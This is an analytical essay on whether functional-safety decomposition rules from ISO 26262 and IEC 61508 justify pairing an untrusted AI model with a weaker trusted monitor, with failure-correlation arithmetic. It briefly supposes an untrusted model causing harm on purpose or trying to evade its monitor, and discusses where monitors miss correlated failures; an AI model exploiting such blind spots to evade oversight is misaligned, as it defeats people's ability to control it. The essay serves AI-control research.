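# Meeting a strict safety requirement with an untrusted AI model and a trusted monitor

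## What does it mean to split a strict safety requirement between two components?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with the harm electrical, electronic and software-driven equipment can cause when it malfunctions. The car industry's main standard for it is ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508, which is an older standard for industry in general. The formal definition of functional safety, repeated in the introduction to a companion standard (ISO, 2022), is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in such systems.

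Engineers who follow ISO 26262 can meet a very strict safety requirement with two components that each meet a less strict one, provided the two are independent enough. The same reasoning might apply to a pair of AI models, where a capable but untrusted model does the work and a weaker, trusted model checks it. Whether it does depends on what engineers are claiming when they split a requirement this way.

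### From a hazard to an integrity level

In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues applied the early steps of ISO 26262 to two generic steering designs for the US Department of Transportation. They first listed hazards, which are ways the whole vehicle could become dangerous, such as the car moving sideways further or faster than the driver commanded, or in the opposite direction. They then looked for malfunctions that could cause this hazard, such as a sensor that reads the driver's turning force in the wrong direction, or a control module that turns the rear wheels without a steering command. Each hazard gets a safety goal, the top-level safety requirement on the system. Here it would be something like "the car shall not steer without a command".

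How strict that requirement has to be depends on the risk. Analysts rate each hazard for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (whether the driver could still prevent the harm). Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D. Hazards below A are labeled QM, for quality management, and carry no safety integrity requirement. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the full table. A hazard is rated D only if it has the worst rating on all three scales, and one step down on any of them lowers the level to C. Some kinds of unwanted braking and self-steering are rated D, while a failed brake light is rated B.

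Every requirement that engineers derive from the safety goal then inherits the goal's level. The level mainly determines how rigorous the work must be. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the ASIL as the degree of rigour required in such things as testing and documentation. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for handling software errors at level D, recommends it at C, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B.

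People often attach failure rates to the levels too. Lohn's rough figures are one failure in a hundred million hours for ASIL D and one in a million for ASIL A. For equipment that operates only occasionally, the general-purpose levels of IEC 61508 run from about one failure in ten uses at SIL 1 to one in ten thousand at SIL 4. But Lohn concedes that treating the levels as simple failure rates does the standards a disservice. According to the aviation software standard DO-178C, which Lohn quotes, nobody can quantify software errors the way they can random hardware failures. An integrity level is a claim about reliability, and for software the rigour of the work supports that claim.

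### Random and systematic failures

Software gets this treatment because it fails differently from hardware. Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times, and the ILO Encyclopaedia gives wear and tear as their typical source. A systematic failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever the conditions for it recur. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), the official IEC entry, adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. A solder joint that cracks in one car is a random failure, while a sign error in the steering software is a systematic one, present in every car that runs that software.

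Software has only systematic failures. The chip it runs on can fail at random, but that counts as a hardware failure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the usual explanation that a program in a given state always returns the same output for the same input, so the safety standards set no probability targets for software.

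Trained models belong in the same category, although this is contested. A trained model has no ordinary written specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training examples take its place, and a gap or accidental pattern in the examples becomes a flaw in the model. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Such a model is liable to misclassify dogs in snow repeatedly, and so is every copy of it.

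The objection is that machine learning is entirely statistical. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes counting an AI system's errors against the budget for random failures, since its behaviour is probabilistic, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise calls all machine-learning models stochastic by nature. The objection has some merit, because a language model usually picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same request can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

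But the source of the randomness matters. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats an image-recognition network's errors as random in its calculations because the images arrive at random, but it notes that the network is deterministic and will repeat the same mistake on the same image. A language model's outputs are sampled at random, but training set the probabilities, and they stay the same until somebody changes the model or its settings. So a tendency to fail on a certain kind of request is a systematic flaw, even if the failure appears only one time in fifty.

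Safety standards do not yet have a settled way to classify the errors of AI components. ISO (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, lists the "output insufficiencies" of AI components separately from both systematic errors and random hardware errors. However they are classified, these errors recur when the same conditions recur, which makes them hard to fix by adding a second component.

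### Redundancy, and what decomposition adds

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do a safety job. Identical copies work well against random failures, such as a cracked joint, because two controllers will rarely fail in the same way at the same time. They offer almost no protection against systematic failures, such as a sign error in a program, because both copies will produce the same wrong output. *Systematic failure*, from the certification company exida, states that simple redundancy cannot prevent such failures. The second component has to be different, and even that may not be enough. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines diversity as different solutions to the same requirement and notes that diversity does not guarantee independence.

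In decomposition, engineers replace one strict requirement with two redundant, less strict ones and assign them to sufficiently independent components. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that each of the two must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so splitting a job into two halves does not count as decomposition. In Lohn's example, two ASIL B components together meet an ASIL D requirement. ISO 26262 specifies which pairs of levels can replace a given level.

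The ISO vocabulary also notes that decomposition does not apply to the requirements on random hardware failure. So engineers relax only the rigour with which they guard each component against systematic faults. That is why the practice looks relevant to AI, but it is also a reason to be wary of using it to justify multiplying two small probabilities together.

There are two common ways to arrange the components. In the first, two equal channels do the same job. Becker and colleagues describe a steering system with two controllers that switches to a safe state, such as a mechanical backup, as soon as an internal fault makes them disagree. It can do this without identifying which controller is faulty. With three controllers, the system can take a vote, shut out the one that disagrees and keep steering.

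In the second arrangement, a main function does the work and a monitor checks it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this layout to an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. The AI component gives better performance, and a much simpler monitor can block its output when the value leaves a safe range. The strict requirement then falls on the monitor, which engineers can feasibly build to a high level because it is simple. But if the monitor can't step in for every way the AI component can fail, some of the safety requirements stay with the AI component. In a variant called the Simplex architecture, the monitor hands control to a simpler and safer controller instead of just blocking the output. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this variant to systems built on neural networks.

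A checker doesn't need to be able to do the main job. It can satisfy "the car shall not steer without a command" by blocking bad commands, even if it can't steer the car through a corner. This only works if blocking a command leaves the car safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard's tacit assumption, that a car becomes safe once the faulty function is off, is false for a car that is driving itself.

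### The same layout with two AI models

In the AI version, a capable model does work such as writing code or running commands on a company's servers. Calling this model untrusted means only that nobody accepts any claim that it behaves safely, though its developers may well expect it to. A weaker model, the trusted monitor, reads the untrusted model's output before it takes effect, and blocks anything that looks dangerous or passes it to a person. Blocking a chat reply is usually harmless, but blocking an action when the model is halfway through moving a database may not be.

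This is the main-function-and-checker layout used in conventional engineering, except that the checker is also an AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes the usual "safety cage" as a non-AI component around an AI one, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) likewise covers the use of non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. A non-AI checker suits a battery because an engineer can specify the safe range as a pair of numbers. Nobody can do this for a thousand-line change to a program, so the checker has to be able to read the change. It is therefore a trained model too, with systematic flaws of its own.

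Calling the monitor "trusted" means that its developers judge it unlikely to cause harm on purpose, not that it is good at its job. A small model that overlooks every third dangerous command could be fully trusted in this sense, because it overlooks them out of incompetence. In Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Formalization*, Ozzie Gooen similarly distinguishes accident risk, which comes from bugs and errors, from defection risk, which comes from a system pursuing a harmful goal. Trust in the monitor is a judgement about its defection risk, so no amount of trust can establish an integrity level, which is a claim about reliability and rigour, and therefore about accidents. A model's weakness is often part of the reason for believing that it could not carry out a deliberate deception, but it also makes the model a poorer checker.

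### The analogy as an argument

The analogy is appealing because, if two components could share a strict safety requirement, neither would have to meet it alone. The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Lohn calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to make only one error in a thousand hours, and the lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter.

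People have made the case in print. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level such as B, along with a verified safe state, and presents this as ASIL decomposition. Gooen applies decomposition to AI systems more generally in Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition*, an undated page that matches a machine-learning component with a rule-based check. Gooen wrote it with substantial help from the AI model Claude and warns in Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site* that some of the details may be invented, so it is better evidence that the idea is in circulation than that the idea is sound. Both proposals keep the conventional kind of checker. With a trained model in that role, the strongest version of the argument goes like this:

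1. Engineers may meet a strict safety requirement with two redundant components built to lower levels, provided the two are sufficiently independent.
2. An untrusted model and a trusted monitor are redundant in the required sense. A dangerous output does harm only if the untrusted model produces it and the monitor lets it through, so it is enough for either one to do its part.
3. The two fail independently enough. The situations in which the untrusted model produces something dangerous are not, to any great extent, the situations in which the monitor would miss it.
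4. This remains true if the untrusted model causes harm on purpose, and the monitor does not help it.
5. Developers can show that the monitor meets whatever level the split leaves to it, given that the untrusted model comes with no accepted claim of its own.
6. Therefore the pair meets the strict requirement, even though nobody could show that either model meets it alone.

The argument doesn't require the monitor to be as capable as the untrusted model. Where stopping is safe, the monitor can also raise frequent false alarms, because they lose some work but don't reduce safety. Only premise 4 has no counterpart in a steering system. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a sensor that reads the steering force backwards is no more likely to do so when the monitor is likely to miss the error.

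## What do safety standards allow, and what do they ask in return?

The argument's first premise is that two components built to lower safety levels can together meet a strict requirement. Written standards allow this under certain conditions. For cars, the rules are in Part 9 of ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018. ISO marked that edition for revision in July 2024, but its replacement was still at the working-draft stage in April 2026.

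### The permitted splits

Microchip's *Rationale*, a chipmaker's guide to designing safe circuits, lists the splits that ISO 26262 permits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the original requirement. A component labelled B(D) meets one half of a level D requirement and follows the rules for level B, but some duties stay at level D. According to ISO's vocabulary for the standard, these include confirmation measures, which are the reviews, audits and assessments that check the safety work itself. The targets for random hardware failures also stay at level D.

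Engineers can split a requirement more than once. *Functional Safety Decomposition*, a blog post with a longer version of the table, splits B(D) again into A(D) and A(D). So four level A components could in principle share a level D requirement, as long as each could satisfy it alone and all four were independent enough of one another.

The table follows a simple addition rule. Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018), in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, count QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and accept a split if the parts add up to at least the original level. Their example is a car with electric brakes that loses braking at the rear wheels if its main and auxiliary batteries both fail. That hazard has level C, so A for one battery and B for the other would be enough. But the same pair of failures contributes to losing the brakes on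 all four wheels, which has level D, so the two batteries' levels have to add up to 4.

Using two B components instead of one D component is attractive because they cost less to develop. Parker and colleagues use rule-of-thumb development costs of 10 for A, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D, so the two B components cost 40 in total and the D component costs 50.

Engineers can use the lower levels only if they can show that the components are independent enough. Otherwise, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019), both requirements inherit the original level. Engineers who planned to build two B components would then have to build two D components, which is worse than not splitting the requirement.

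### Why nobody should multiply the levels

The table can't have come from a probability calculation, even though adding levels resembles adding exponents, which is how one multiplies powers of ten. *Functional Safety Decomposition* does explain the practice as such a calculation, using the example of an aircraft with two engines. If each engine fails on one flight in a hundred thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in ten billion. That reasoning works for engines wearing out, but it doesn't explain the table's origin.

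Microchip puts the hardware targets for levels B and C at between 10 and 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, and for level D at between 1 and 10. At the upper ends of these ranges, that is one failure in ten million hours for B and one in a hundred million for D. If two independent B components each have a one in ten million chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in a hundred trillion, which is a million times lower than level D's upper limit. The standard would therefore be far stricter than necessary if multiplication were the reason for the rule.

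Multiplying failure rates would also be inconsistent with the table. B and C share the same hardware range, so the calculation would rate B with A as highly as C with A. But the table accepts C with A for a level D requirement, and B with A only for level C. The calculation also can't be applied to the split of D into D and QM, because QM has no failure rate.

The multiplication is also often done wrong. FS Micro, a Japanese site on functional safety, points out that squaring a failure rate gives a quantity per hour squared, which is not a failure rate. The result must also be multiplied by the time the first fault can go unnoticed before the second occurs. If that time is the life of the car, say 10,000 hours of driving, two B components fail together about once in ten billion hours. That is worse than the first figure, but still a hundred times better than level D.

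An engineer can't use this arithmetic to relax the hardware targets, because the split doesn't change them. The split does lower the demands for systematic faults, but the table gives no failure rates for those. An engineer can use the sum to check whether a split is permitted, but not to estimate how often the resulting pair will fail.

### A function and its own monitor

Any row of the table might be suitable for two channels that do the same job. But when one component does the work and the other only checks it, the standard has a more specific rule for which one gets the higher level.

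*ASILデコンポジション (2)*, by the Japanese safety consultant sakurai (2018), gives the example of a control unit that must never switch on a certain function by mistake while the car is moving. The requirement has level D because a mistake on a motorway could kill someone. Software on a microcontroller decides when to send the "on" signal. To relax the requirement on that software, sakurai imposes it on both the microcontroller and a separate, fairly simple hardware circuit that can cut the signal off. Neither may send the signal while the car is moving.

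Clause 5.4.7 of Part 9 covers this arrangement. As sakurai reads it, the higher level goes to the safety mechanism, the part that catches the fault, so the circuit becomes D(D) and the microcontroller QM(D). The QM label puts no safety requirement on the microcontroller for systematic faults, so the company can go on developing its software as it always has. The chip still has to meet the level D targets for random hardware failures, and the discussion under the article cites clause 5.4.12 as requiring later integration work to stay at the original level.

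A reader named Wyatt pointed out that when two level A components share a level B requirement, either one can detect a fault and put the system into a safe state, but when the split is QM and B, only the monitor can. Wyatt asked whether ISO 26262 really allows a system with no redundancy in detecting failures. In reply, sakurai said that the standard requires safety mechanisms where they are necessary, and a monitor can be one, but it never requires a redundant architecture.

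The reply seems right as a reading of the standard, but it also concedes Wyatt's point. The main function formally has a redundant requirement, but nobody has to supply evidence, at any level of rigour, that the function meets it. The case against systematic faults therefore depends on the monitor alone. This works well in sakurai's example because the circuit is simple. The engineers have moved all of the difficulty to the part where it is easiest to deal with, instead of dividing it between the two parts.

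### The rule in IEC 61508

Under IEC 61508, engineers instead start with components that already have a rating and work out what rating they can claim for the combination.

The rating is called systematic capability and runs from SC 1 to SC 4. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) gives the standard's definition, which is roughly how confident one can be that a component is protected well enough against systematic faults for the SIL with the same number. A temperature sensor with SC 2 is good enough in this respect for a SIL 2 system, provided the buyer installs and maintains it according to its safety manual. Manufacturers can earn the rating by following the prescribed development process or by showing a sufficient record of use.

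According to Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity*, two components can together reach a systematic capability (SC) one level above that of the weaker component, so two SC 2 components can form an SC 3 system. The components must be sufficiently independent, and a systematic fault in one must not defeat the safety function unless there is also a fault in the other.

Combining components can raise the claim by only one level, however many components the engineers add. In Reeve's examples, three SC 2 components still make SC 3, and an SC 1 component combined with an SC 2 component makes only SC 2, the same as the SC 2 component alone. Microchip adds that a component can be used in this way only once. Engineers therefore can't build combinations out of other combinations, whereas ISO 26262 allows repeated splitting.

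The standards give increasing credit for extra components as protection against random hardware failures, but only one step of credit against design flaws, however many components are added. In Reeve's example, three redundant components can tolerate two hardware faults, so the hardware arrangement would support SIL 4. Their systematic capability reaches only SC 3, however, and the system may claim only the lower level.

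The rule has puzzled specialists. In *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, Ricque (2013) asked a system safety mailing list how to apply it. Matthew Squair answered that the clause probably made sense only if the second fault was meant to be independent of the first. Ricque then asked whether anybody could state the function that leads from such a definition to a compliant design. The complaint is reasonable. The rule allows a fixed step from SC 2 to SC 3 on the condition that the two components are sufficiently independent, and the real engineering question is how independent they are.

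### Sufficient independence

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, as explained by exida, defines independence in terms of dependent failures. Two failures are dependent if the probability of both occurring is not the product of their separate probabilities. This happens when one event makes both components fail (a common-cause failure) or when one component's failure makes the other fail (a cascading failure). Two components are independent if no failure of either kind can violate a safety goal.

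Freedom from interference is a weaker condition than independence, though people often confuse the two. It rules out only the cascading failures that would violate a safety goal. Two controllers that share a power supply may be free from interference because neither can harm the other, but both will stop if the supply does. Freedom from interference can be enough when unrelated functions share a computer, but a split requirement needs full independence.

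Dependent failure analysis is the procedure for checking this. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, it aims to identify single events or causes that could defeat the required independence and violate a safety requirement. The microcontroller and cut-off circuit from sakurai are a convenient example.

The analysts start with causes that could make both parts fail. Both parts depend on a reading of whether the car is moving. Suppose that reading comes from the same speed sensor, and the sensor sticks at zero. The microcontroller can then send the signal while the car is moving, and the circuit will let it through. Heat, electrical noise and the power supply are other obvious possible causes. Less obvious ones include a specification that gives both design teams the same wrong speed threshold, or a shared test procedure that doesn't include driving at walking pace.

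A failure in one part could also spread to the other. A short circuit in the microcontroller might lower the voltage that the cut-off circuit depends on. If the monitor were a program on the same chip, a fault in the main program might overwrite the monitor's memory or use up the processor time it needs.

The analysts then ask whether each cause and each path could plausibly violate the safety goal, and they remove or protect against any that could. A second speed sensor that works on a different principle would solve the first problem. Microchip's list of remedies includes using different methods and types of equipment for the two parts, and making sure that they share no procedures for operation, maintenance or testing and no components or services whose failure would be dangerous. If nobody can find a remedy for a serious shared cause, the requirements go back to their original level.

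The analysts also have to decide which combinations of failures matter. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. The system will miss the error if both readings are wrong but less than 5 °C apart. When a system compares two processors cycle by cycle, it misses a failure only if both fail in exactly the same way. The failures of a function and its monitor don't have to be similar to matter, because a dangerous output gets through whenever the function produces one and the monitor doesn't flag it.

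How much independence is sufficient is a matter of judgement. According to Reeve, IEC 61508 requires a common-cause analysis to justify the claim of independence, and the independence must be commensurate with the SIL. Kenexis adds that the components must be independent in how people use them as well as in their design. Neither source gives a numerical threshold for sufficient independence. Engineers have numerical methods for common causes of hardware failure, but the permitted splits don't depend on them.

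### How engineers misuse the rule

The standard critique comes from Ward and Crozier (2012), two safety engineers at the British consultancy MIRA. *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262* argues that "requirements decomposition" would be a better name, because engineers are supposed to split a requirement, not a component. According to FS Micro's account of their argument, people often treat the lower level as the goal. They ask how to break a level D safety goal into level B elements before checking whether the architecture contains two independent ways of meeting the requirement. FS Micro adds that this question is typical in Japan, where companies often assign a low level first.

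One faulty split, for a car that steers with all four wheels, gives one requirement to the front-wheel steering and another to the rear-wheel steering, each at a reduced level. FS Micro explains that neither half satisfies the original requirement alone, because the rear wheels can't keep the car on course if the front wheels jam at full left lock. The two halves also aren't independent, because they take their commands from the same control unit.

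Parker and colleagues call the practical application of decomposition "fraught with difficulty" and partly blame ISO 26262, which they say has too few examples and often leads to mistakes because it is unclear. Their remedy is software that traces how failures spread through a model of the system and then picks the cheapest valid combination of levels. The case for automation is strong, since the software had to handle more than 11,000 combinations of failures in the braking example.

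But software of this kind doesn't settle whether the failures are independent. Parker and colleagues treat the combinations of failures in their model as showing the independence that decomposition needs, but a combination shows only that the hazard requires both failures. If the model omits a common cause, the software will treat the two failures as independent and approve the lower requirements. Someone still has to identify common causes, such as a speed sensor that sticks at zero.

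### What the guidance on machine learning adds

The table and its conditions predate the use of large trained models in safety work and fit them poorly. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but its use for safety-related software is controversial. Two more recent documents are meant to help.

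ISO/PAS 8800 is the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, describe it as filling gaps in ISO 26262, which does not deal with failures caused by inadequate training data. The new specification covers how to collect and maintain datasets, verify a trained model, watch it after deployment and argue that it is safe. Their account traces wrong outputs back through properties such as robustness to weaknesses in development, for example data that leave out some driving conditions. This helps find shared causes, because two models whose data leave out the same conditions may well fail in those conditions, but it is not a new way to divide an integrity level. Scholz and colleagues also complain that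 engineers have little guidance on using the specification together with the older standards.

The other document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI that covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. Because it is a technical report, it contains only guidance, and nobody can breach it. Ladkin warns that courts and other outsiders may still treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

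Ladkin mainly objects to the report's picture of an AI system, in which a trained model holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm uses it, for instance to make a prediction. Ladkin compares this with NASA's experiments on an F-15, in which a neural network helped produce the commands that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The report's architecture has no proper place for commands like these, which acted on the aircraft directly. Ladkin sets language models aside, but an AI model that runs commands on a company's servers is more like the flight controller than like a model that only makes predictions.

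Unlike these two documents, an earlier proposal gives a rule for pairing a trained model with a monitor. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) sets out five ways to bring a learned component into line with the functional safety standards. The first is to add a monitor that detects dangerous behaviour and then stops the component or outputs a safe value instead. If the engineers analyse common-cause and cascading failures between the component and the monitor and remove the underlying causes, they may treat the component as not safety-related, which in a car means QM. They must then build the monitor to the component's full original safety level.

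Their second concept is closer to what many people imagine as AI models checking one another. It uses three or more learned components with different model designs, training data and development teams. Morikawa and Matsubara doubt that this diversity justifies a lower level for each component. They know of no method other than ASIL decomposition for lowering a level once the hazard analysis has set it, so each component may still need measures against systematic failures at the original level.

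*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and more optimistic. It proposes applying decomposition within a single large model. Separate branches would process camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, so that the model could keep working if one sensor failed. The paper compares this separation to the standard's requirement that redundant parts have no common cause of failure.

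The comparison holds for a broken sensor, but not for much else. In the implementation Kirchner and colleagues describe, the system projects the lidar points onto the camera image, and one vision model processes the combined data. A flaw in that model would affect both sources at once. They leave verifying independence to future work, although ISO 26262 requires it before allowing any reduction in safety requirements.

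### Where the AI pair belongs in the table

Nobody accepts any claim of safe behaviour for an untrusted model, so it fits the ISO 26262 label QM. Each row of the table has exactly one split that includes QM, and in that split the other component keeps the original level. If the requirement on the pair has level D, the untrusted model is QM(D) and the trusted monitor is D(D). The rule for a function and its safety mechanism gives the same result, as does Morikawa and Matsubara's proposal.

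IEC 61508 is no less strict. Its combination rule allows the extra step only when each of the two components has a systematic capability of at least SC 1, and an untrusted model has none. The monitor would therefore have to reach the full level on its own.

A less demanding split, such as B and B, would require developers to show that the untrusted model itself met level B, with a proper specification and rigorous testing against it. A model with that kind of evidence would no longer be untrusted, and much of the reason for having the monitor would be gone.

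Even the QM label may be too high a rating for the untrusted model. A QM component comes from an ordinary quality process, and the label was never meant for a component that might try to evade its monitor.

The monitor's independence still needs checking in this split, and one path between the two models can't be removed. The cut-off circuit in sakurai only has to detect whether the car is moving, so it can ignore everything else the microcontroller does. A trusted monitor has to read what the untrusted model writes, so the QM component's output is the level D component's input. This path remains even if engineers put the two models on separate computers with separate power supplies. Shared causes of failure are also harder to trace than in a circuit, because they may lie in the training data of both models.

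The standards permit pairing an untrusted model with a trusted monitor, but on terms that remove most of the pair's appeal. The developers may use a capable model without proving anything about its behaviour, which is a large benefit. In return, they have to show that the weaker model monitoring it meets the whole requirement, and premise 5 of the argument becomes a claim about the strictest level in the system.

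Some people will find this too harsh. An untrusted model may behave well on all but one task in ten thousand, and a monitor that catches most of the remaining cases would then meaningfully reduce the risk. The table allows no credit for that reduction. To claim any, the developers would have to set the integrity levels aside and argue from measured failure rates, which would require knowing how often the monitor misses the untrusted model's dangerous errors.

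## How much safety does a second component add when failures can be linked?

An argument from measured failure rates starts with each component's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that this probability makes sense even for systematic failures, because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. A program's pfd is the total probability of the demands it can't handle.

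Suppose two components each have a pfd of 0.001, and the system fails only if both fail on the same demand. That could happen once in a million demands, once in a thousand, or never, depending on how the failures are linked.

### From one in a million to one in ten thousand

If two components each fail with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times lower than the chance that a single component fails.

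If they are not independent, the product needs a correction. Littlewood and colleagues show that the chance of both failing is the product of the two pfds plus the covariance of the failures, which measures how much more often they coincide than chance would predict. When both components have the same pfd, p, the covariance can be written in terms of the correlation φ, which is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for failures that always coincide:

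P(both fail) = p² + φp(1 − p)

With p at 0.001 and φ at 0.1, the probability of a joint failure is 0.000001 + 0.0000999, or about one in ten thousand. Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, makes a joint failure about a hundred times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent.

| Correlation φ | Chance that both fail | Improvement over one component |
|---|---|---|
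| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 11 in 1,000,000 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 in 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| 1 | 1,000 in 1,000,000 | none |

Small correlations matter this much because the failures are rare. Squaring p makes the first term tiny, while the second term shrinks only in proportion to p.

The same formula gives p + φ(1 − p) as the chance that the second component fails when the first has failed. In the example this is about 0.1, a hundred times the component's ordinary pfd. For an untrusted model and its monitor, this chance is the monitor's miss rate. A monitor that makes one mistake in a thousand tasks overall could still let through one dangerous output in ten. A developer who tested it on an ordinary mix of tasks would measure its overall error rate, but the safety of the pair depends on its miss rate.

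*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI agents. It shows that when failures are positively dependent, a chain that needs every agent to succeed fails less often than the independence calculation predicts, while a backup arrangement fails more often, because the failures tend to happen together. The paper also derives limits that hold whatever the dependence. By the same reasoning, the chance that both components fail can't exceed the smaller of their two pfds, which here is 0.001.

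### Setting aside a share of failures as common

Engineers rarely know φ. For hardware, they commonly use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share, β, of each component's failures comes from causes that affect both components, and that the rest are independent. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines β as the probability that a failure affects every working channel, given that it affects one.

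With β at 5%, the common failures contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. Each component's remaining pfd is 0.00095, and squaring that adds only 0.0000009. The total is about one in twenty thousand, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. If both components became ten times more reliable and β stayed the same, the pair would become about ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times expected under independence.

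When failures are rare, the share of common failures (β) almost equals the correlation (φ), so a 5% share corresponds to a correlation of very nearly 0.05.

IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) says the checklist has 37 questions covering eight kinds of defence against common causes. Each answer earns a score that counts towards β. IEC (2010) describes this as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures. Somebody could write a similar checklist for two AI models, but the standard would give no basis for converting its score into a value for β.

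A more basic problem is that a single correlation coefficient may not describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies from one input to the next. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) raised this doubt in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* and based their model on that variation.

### Why separate teams can fail on the same demands

Eckhardt and Lee imagined the population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each demand x, some share of those programs would fail. Later writers call this share the demand's difficulty, θ(x).

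Now suppose that two teams work without any contact, so that their programs are independent draws from the population. On any particular demand, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random demand is the average of θ² over all the demands the system meets, and by a standard identity this equals:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two pfds. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true. So even perfectly separate development almost never produces independent failures.

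Consider again the pair with a pfd of 0.001 each. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each hard demand causes one in ten of the programs that could have been written to fail. The other 99% never cause a failure. Each program then has an average pfd of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Both programs fail on a given hard demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in ten thousand. A correlation of 0.1 gives about the same result. The two programs share no code, sensors or programmers, but a failure of the first is evidence that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of the second more likely.

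Littlewood and colleagues describe a worse case, with five possible demands and four possible programs. One demand accounts for 99% of use and every program handles it, while the other four vary in difficulty. On average, a single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, both programs in a pair would fail together on about 0.003% of demands. The actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, so adding a second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

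These results assume that both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and so find different demands difficult. There are now two difficulty functions, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + covariance of θA and θB

This covariance can be negative if the demands that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. The two methods would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This would happen with an untrusted model and a monitor if the monitor worked best on the kinds of task where the model was most likely to go wrong.

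Nobody should count on negative covariance between failures. For two components that each have a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, negative covariance can at most reduce the chance of joint failure from one in a million to zero, while positive covariance can raise it to one in a thousand. Negative covariance is also very hard to demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment with planted errors that found a negative correlation, but the calculation needed 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, and a real project has only one of each.

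Using different methods still helps when the covariance is positive, provided the methods are equally good on average. If one method is much worse, its programs may fail so often that a mixed pair is less reliable than two programs written with the better method. This trade-off matters for trusted monitors because they are weaker models by design. A monitor whose blind spots are very different from the untrusted model's could still miss more dangerous outputs than a stronger, more similar monitor would.

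The failures are independent if difficulty is constant for just one of the two components. If a monitor missed the same share of dangerous outputs on every task, its misses would be unrelated to the untrusted model's errors, whatever pattern those errors followed. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues use this fact to analyse a nuclear reactor's protection system with two channels, only one of which contains software. They could divide the demands into fewer than twenty types and estimate how often the hardware failed on each, but for the software they had only an overall probability of failure on demand (pfd).

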